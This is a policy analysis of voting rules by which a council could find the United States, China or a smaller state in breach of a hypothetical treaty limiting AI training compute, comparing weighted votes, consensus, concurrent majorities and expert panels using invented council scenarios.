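Without a cap, the United States decides everything by itself at the two lower thresholds, so it could condemn any other member and could never be condemned against its will. At 85 per cent, China has almost as much influence as the United States with only a fifth as many votes, because a decision without China needs all seven other members.

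The cap is of limited help under a simple majority. The United States is still decisive far more often than its 40 per cent share suggests, while China has three times as many votes as each of the six smaller states but only slightly more influence. Raising the threshold to 85 per cent makes power more equal but gives the United States and China a veto each.

### Two groups in place of weights

Suppose the same eight members have one vote each, and a finding needs a majority in each of two groups. One group is the AI-capable states, the United States and China, and the other is the remaining six states. A majority of two is two, so both AI-capable states must agree, along with at least four of the other six.

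This rule has the same winning combinations as the capped weights with an 85 per cent threshold, so the index is the same, with 21 per cent each for the United States and China and 10 per cent for each of the others. Each of those two countries can veto a finding against itself.

Kyoto avoided this problem because its industrialized group was large. By 2008 the group included 39 parties to the Protocol, represented by about four people who did not formally speak for their governments, so no single state could block a finding. In a group of only two states, protecting the group means giving each state a veto.

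### When the accused state votes no

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a finding because the accused state will almost certainly vote no. The next table shows, with that vote set to no, how many of the 128 possible combinations of the other seven members' votes would produce a finding. A higher number means the rule gives the accused state less protection.

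| Rule | United States accused | China accused | One of the other six accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, more than 50% | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Capped weights, more than 50% | 7 | 57 | 59 |
| Capped weights, two thirds | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| Capped weights, 85% | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Majorities among the two AI-capable states and the other six | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Weighting votes by capability therefore makes it harder to reach a finding against the states most able to break an AI treaty than against the others. Under capped weights and a simple majority, a finding against the United States needs votes from China and at least five of the six smaller states, while a finding against China needs votes from only the United States and two of the smaller states.

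Computing power would also be an awkward basis for votes in a treaty that limits it. Governments would gain influence by building more data centres. If a state hid some of its capacity, the official weights would be wrong when the council voted on that case.

### What could reduce the problem

A treaty could exclude the accused state's votes and calculate the threshold from those that remain. In the invented council, this would remove the veto but could let the accused state's main rival make a finding alone. If the United States is accused and weights are uncapped, China holds 60 per cent of the remaining votes, enough for a simple majority. If China is accused, the United States holds 88 per cent, enough even for the 85 per cent threshold.

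With capped weights, neither the United States nor China could condemn the other alone. At a two-thirds threshold, the United States would need two other states to condemn China, and China would need three to condemn the United States. The six smaller states could condemn the United States without China, but only if they all agreed. A lower cap would make the positions of the United States and China more alike, but the lower the cap, the closer the weights come to equal votes and the less purpose they serve.

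Excluding the accused state from the vote works no better when the capable group has only two members. If the United States were accused, China, a hostile rival, would cast the group's only vote, so the rule would no longer protect the United States from governments that do not share its burdens or interests. And if the two governments had quietly agreed not to condemn each other, either could still protect the other.

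Another way to remove the veto is to use the Seabed Authority's wording, under which a chamber blocks a decision if a majority of it opposes the decision, rather than if a majority fails to support it. One no vote is not a majority in a chamber of two, so the United States and China could block a finding only together. If two thirds of the full council's eight members also had to approve the finding, a finding against the United States would need the votes of China and five of the six others.

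Enlarging the capable group would do more. Suppose three of the six smaller states join it because they host large data centres or make essential chips or chipmaking equipment. The capable group would then have five members and the other group three, and a finding would need three votes in the first and two in the second. If the accused state votes no, a finding passes in 20 of the 128 possible combinations of the other seven states' votes when the accused is in the larger group, and in 16 when it is in the smaller one. Members of the two groups would have nearly equal protection, and the United States would need at least two allies in the same group to block a finding.

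Excluding the accused from the larger group would not change the number of votes needed, since a majority of five and a majority of four are both three. The choice of members would be contentious because many of the countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment are American allies. The United States might therefore get two other members to side with it more easily than China could. The treaty would need a published test for membership, and even a neutral test could produce a group that China considered biased.

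Intelsat's headcount rule could also let a near-unanimous council override the weights. Under the two-thirds threshold alone, the capped council could not condemn the United States in any of the 128 combinations. If any six of the eight members could also make a finding, whatever their weights, it could do so in 8 of them. The six yes votes could come from all the smaller states, or from China and five of them. The United States would keep its extra weight on budgets and technical policy, but would need two other states to vote with it to block a finding against itself.

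## Which rule would suit a finding against the United States or China over AI

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement in force has a procedure for finding a state in breach. The United States and China have started to talk about AI, Britain wants an international compact, and researchers have drafted detailed treaties. Anyone who turns these efforts into binding limits will have to decide who judges a breach. A rule that works against a smaller state may fail against the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI.

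### AI diplomacy in late 2026

The current talks grew out of a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) records that China's foreign ministry then confirmed plans for an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Xi visited the United States in September, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, including a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nothing on Xinhua's list limits AI development, so neither country has yet made a promise about it that a treaty body could judge.

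After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Inspectors could hardly check such a promise, because they would have to know who approved an attack and how much the AI system had contributed.

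Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), sets out four "guardrails". Under two of them, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how developers manage risks. These duties would fall mainly on companies, and the announcement contains no procedure for judging a government.

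Few past votes help predict how governments would divide over such a finding. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four UN Security Council meetings on AI between July 2023 and April 2025, none of which included a vote.

### A draft treaty run by two states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent the building of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task), has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require training above 10²² to be monitored. The ban is strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. An Executive Council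 would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members, and a technical body would monitor training.

Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of a breach notifies that state and the Council. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to adjudicate. If the Council "determines there was a violation", it can order extra monitoring, make the offending state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

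Article XI sets no voting rule for this decision, but Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Council. The draft does not define "proactive", but a finding seems to qualify, and MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as acting by "unanimous consensus". Neither article excludes a Council member from judging its own case. The United States and China could therefore each block a finding against itself, and other members of the treaty would have no vote.

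| Decision in the draft | Who must agree | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both countries | The run does not start |
| Tightening the limits in an emergency | The technical body's Director-General for 30 days, then both countries | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Both countries | No inspection |
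| Finding a violation | Both countries | No finding |
| Using force or sabotage to stop dangerous AI development | Any one state with "credible evidence" | The action can go ahead |
| Finding that such an action was unjustified | Both countries | No finding |

If the United States and China each have a veto, either country can stop a declared training run before it starts, which favours caution. But once one of them has trained a model in secret, the veto favours the violator, because that country can block a finding against itself.

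Scher and colleagues model the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors and the inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But their draft leaves out the voting rules that stop an accused state from blocking the Board's decisions or an inspection.

This gap is dangerous because Article XII allows states to take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres, as a last resort without first obtaining a finding. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade states to wait for a ruling, though they accept that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself. If the United States or China suspected the other of a breach, the accused could block the ruling, so the accuser would have little reason to wait.

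The Council could admit more members, which would bring in governments less directly involved in the rivalry, but under consensus each new member would also gain a veto.

### MAGIC, Intelsat and a proposal with an end date

An older proposal would have left less room for rival national projects. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) described an organisation, founded by treaty and open to many states, that would share the benefits of its research. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposed making MAGIC the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across mental tasks) and capping the computing power that others could use worldwide. Any large training run outside the consortium would have been suspect, so the factual question in a compliance case would have been simpler.

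*Taking control* also promised "democratic oversight", but that could mean very different voting rules. Countries without advanced AI could outvote the United States and China if each state had one vote, while those two could dominate if votes were based on computing power. A consortium modelled on Intelsat could use weighted votes to run its research and equal votes to judge breaches, as Intelsat did for satellites.

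One option in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is to limit training for a fixed term, after which the members vote on an extension. Finke recommends a fixed period followed by conditions that a new organisation would set, with a right to leave in extraordinary circumstances. Votes on extension and on breach could affect each other, because a state accused shortly before the term ended could refuse to extend the treaty unless the others dropped the case.

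### How AI differs from the nuclear cases

Two states dominate advanced AI. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues think the next closest countries would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In a case against either state, the best-informed accuser would be the other, its main rival. Many other governments would depend on one of the two for chips or AI services. The United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips in November, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. A council member that relied on American chips would have to consider such measures before voting against the United States.

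The evidence would also be unusually hard to share. Inspectors might need to examine training code and data, which companies treat as trade secrets, or enter a military data centre. The MIRI draft would require the technical body to give the United States and China everything it learned, while other states could receive sensitive information when the Council invited them to its debates. The draft also protects anonymous whistleblowers. These precautions are sensible, but in a larger council they would leave most members voting on evidence they could not check. In 2011, governments gave a similar reason for doubting the case against Syria, which had started with American intelligence.

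Even honest experts may disagree about whether a training run exceeded a limit. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders estimate it from chips, electricity and the properties of the finished model. Because public data was lacking, Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some of the models they compared. Errors in such estimates would lead inspectors to accuse companies that had complied or to miss real breaches. A treaty can reduce the problem with precise definitions and access to developers' records, but computation will still be an imperfect guide to danger, because better methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations.

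Time matters more here than in most nuclear cases. The IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005, after two and a half years of intensive inspections. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the draft's 10²⁴ limit in a little over two days, when the accused state would still have most of its five days left to answer the complaint. A limit of 10²⁶ would give a council longer, since even 100,000 such chips would need 23 days to reach it. After the run, the developer could copy the finished model to other computers, so a late finding might not contain the danger.

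The accused state could also leave the treaty. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice and obliges a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters, but nobody could easily force the United States or China to do so. Finke suggests four months' notice, so that members could leave before an outsider caught up; the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The OPCW needed a year to get from its investigators' first report on Syria to a penalty, so with four months' notice an accused state could leave long before a similar process ended.

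A state that leaves a treaty can still face consequences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the withdrawal has never been universally recognised. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. The Council could not impose sanctions on the United States or China in the same way, because each has a veto.

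Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless members had some technical means of stopping each other's AI development. If reputation is the main motive, a finding against one of them would matter mostly through its effect on other governments, companies and the public, and it would do little if only the accused state's rivals believed it.

### One case, three accused states

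Suppose a future treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations unless its members agree to them. Inspectors report an undeclared run that has used, or is on course to use, about 2 × 10²⁶. Their lowest estimate is above the limit. The run would take about seven weeks on 100,000 H100 chips working at half their peak speed.

A hypothetical council of 15 states considers the report. Its members are the United States and four close allies, China and two close partners, and seven states in neither camp. Five members count as AI-capable: the United States, two of its allies, China and one of the seven.

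The evidence is the same in each version of the case, but the accused state changes. When a smaller state from outside both camps is accused, both great powers and most of the other states support the finding. When China is accused, it and its two partners vote no, the American camp votes yes, and three of the seven vote yes while four abstain. When the United States is accused, it and its allies vote no, China's camp votes yes, and the seven split the same way. The AI-capable state among the seven abstains in both of these versions. The column headings show the votes as yes–no–abstain.

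| Rule | Who can block a finding | Smaller state (12–1–2) | China (8–3–4) | United States (6–5–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any member | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Consensus of the United States and China alone | Either of them | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Simple majority of those voting | As many no votes as yes votes | Passes | Passes | Passes by one vote |
| Two thirds of all members (10 votes) | Six states that do not vote yes | Passes | Fails by 2 | Fails by 4 |
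| Consensus minus one | Any member except the accused | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Reverse consensus | Only all 15 together | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Majority of all members in each group (3 of the 5 AI-capable states and 6 of the other 10) | Three AI-capable states, or five of the others, that do not vote yes | Passes | Fails by 1 among the other ten | Fails in both groups |

*Consensus* would probably produce a finding only if the accused state admitted the run or wanted to settle. Such a finding would carry great weight, because nobody would dispute it. But the accused state could prolong the talks for as long as delay helped it, and could finish the run in the meantime.

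A rule that required only the United States and China to agree would be useless against either of them, since each could block a finding against itself. The two could condemn a smaller state within days, and the finding would have the power of both behind it, though other governments might see it as an order from the two strongest states.

*Simple majority* could also produce a finding within days, as the IAEA Board showed with Iraq in 1991. The finding against the smaller state would be convincing. In the finding against China, five of the eight yes votes would come from the United States and its allies, so China could call the result a Western verdict. Only six of the 15 members would support the finding against the United States, and it would fail if one abstaining state voted no. Such a finding would put the charge on record but would probably persuade few governments that did not already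 believe it.

*Two thirds of all members* would protect the United States more than China. To block a finding, the United States and its four allies need only one more state to withhold a yes vote, while China and its partners need three. Bargaining might take weeks, as it did at the OPCW in 2016, and much of the training run could be over by then. A successful finding would carry a lot of weight, however, because the American camp would need five of the seven unaligned states to pass one against China, and China's camp would need all seven to pass one against the United States. Leaving out the accused state's vote would not help the sponsors, because two thirds of the remaining 14 members still rounds up to ten.

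*Consensus minus one* could work quickly against an isolated smaller state, and the finding would be hard to dismiss. But either of China's partners could stop the process if China were accused, and any of four allies could do the same if the United States were.

*Reverse consensus* gives the same result whoever is accused, because the council can only reject the experts' finding, and only by consensus. The WTO allows 60 days for that stage, which would be too long for AI, but a treaty could set a deadline of a few days. The investigation would then take up most of the total time. The finding's credibility would depend on the reputation of the experts who made it.

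Under *concurrent majority*, a finding against China fails because states without advanced AI abstain. The group of states with advanced AI does not block it, since the United States and its two allies there supply a majority. When the United States is accused, the same two allies help defeat the finding. A decision would take about as long as under the two-thirds rule, because sponsors would have to bargain in both groups. A successful finding would be valuable if the groups were balanced, but with these groups China would have little reason to trust it.

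The numbers are invented, and governments would lobby and vote differently under different rules. But the advantage of having more allies does not depend on the exact numbers. Only reverse consensus and full consensus treat the three accused states alike, and full consensus does so by letting each of them block the finding.

### The case for agreement between the great powers

A finding that the United States or China rejects may change nothing. Neither would hand over its chips because it had lost a vote, and either could leave the treaty, ending the declarations and inspections that gave other states some view of its AI work. A decision rule that keeps both countries in the treaty may therefore do more to prevent dangerous training than one that produces correct findings but drives them out.

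The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow provide some support for this argument. As Scher and colleagues note, under those treaties each side used its own satellites and other intelligence, alongside inspections, to check the other's compliance. The two governments destroyed thousands of weapons without giving a council of other states the power to judge them. The MIRI draft likewise lets the United States and China each run an independent verification effort.

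But without a judge, each side must either tolerate a suspected breach or act alone. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and the treaty collapsed. An AI treaty that lets a single state bomb data centres on "credible evidence" would be riskier. Consensus would remove the main peaceful step between a complaint and an attack, which is an official judgment. Such a judgment could restrain an accuser with a weak case as well as embarrass a guilty state.

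Scher and colleagues suggest another step, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. Alternatively, chips could require regular approval from several states to keep working. Each country could then respond to a suspected breach without waiting for a vote or resorting to bombing. However, either could also disable its rival's AI industry on a pretext. The victim would want an impartial body to decide whether the shutdown was justified, so a finding would still be needed, but after the response.

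### The case for a vote

Voting lets a council reach a decision when the accused state will never agree. It also makes other governments take a public position or abstain. The United States or China would find it hard to dismiss a clear majority that included states aligned with neither. Such a vote could give companies and governments a reason to stop supplying chips to the accused state or buying services from it, even if the Security Council did nothing.

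The United States and China have both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows such votes. They could accept another treaty that does, especially if the threshold were high enough that hostile states alone would be unlikely to reach it. In the invented council, a two-thirds vote to condemn either great power would need the support of at least five of the seven unaligned states.

The precedent is limited because chemical weapons were of declining military value to the great powers, while the United States and China both treat leadership in AI as important to their security and prosperity. China would also notice that, although equal votes are formally neutral, the United States has more allies and could usually expect a larger group to protect it. A treaty could reserve more seats for unaligned states, but many of them would depend on one side's technology and might abstain regardless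 of the evidence.

Secrecy further weakens the case for voting. If only a few governments can see the full evidence, the rest have to trust the inspectors or follow an ally, so fifteen votes may reflect only two or three independent judgments.

### Splitting the decision

A treaty could have an expert panel decide whether an undeclared run took place and whether even a cautious estimate put it above the limit. The panel's report would take effect without the council's approval. Governments would then vote on penalties or other collective action, perhaps requiring two thirds of all members to agree.

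In the invented case, the experts' finding would stand against all three states, but the council would have enough votes to penalise only the smallest. This is unequal treatment, but governments would at least have an official account of what the United States or China had done, and could respond individually, for example by restricting trade. The experts could also clear an innocent state, as at the WTO.

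A numerical limit suits this division better than many nuclear obligations do. Deciding whether Iran's "failures" amounted to noncompliance took legal and political judgment, while comparing an estimated number of operations with a limit is mostly technical. Under the MIRI draft, anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is also presumed to be aiming to build superintelligence, so experts would not have to prove intent. The draft's restrictions on research would be harder for them to apply, because they cover new methods that would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities, and reasonable experts could disagree about what counts as significant.

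Its main weakness is that it gives power to a few experts, and governments would try to control them through appointments, as the United States did at the WTO. Qualified people would also be scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and most of the companies they count are American or Chinese. Many suitable panellists would have worked for a company in one of the two countries they might have to judge. The treaty could require some panellists from other countries and have a second team recalculate the result from the original evidence, but that team would need access to the same secrets.

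Finke warns that states may reject an expert council's view of overall AI risk because they weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently. A panel that judged only whether a training run exceeded a numerical limit would avoid most of that dispute. If the accused state refused access, the panel might be unable to judge even that, but the treaty could make refusing access a separate breach. The experts could establish that breach without knowing what happened inside the data centre.

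The United States and China might still resist. China could prefer experts to a council in which the United States has more allies, but it would worry about foreign inspectors in sensitive facilities. The United States has less to fear from a vote, and its experience at the WTO has made it wary of experts whose rulings it cannot block. Leaving penalties to a separate vote might make the arrangement easier for both to accept, because each could expect enough support to block them.
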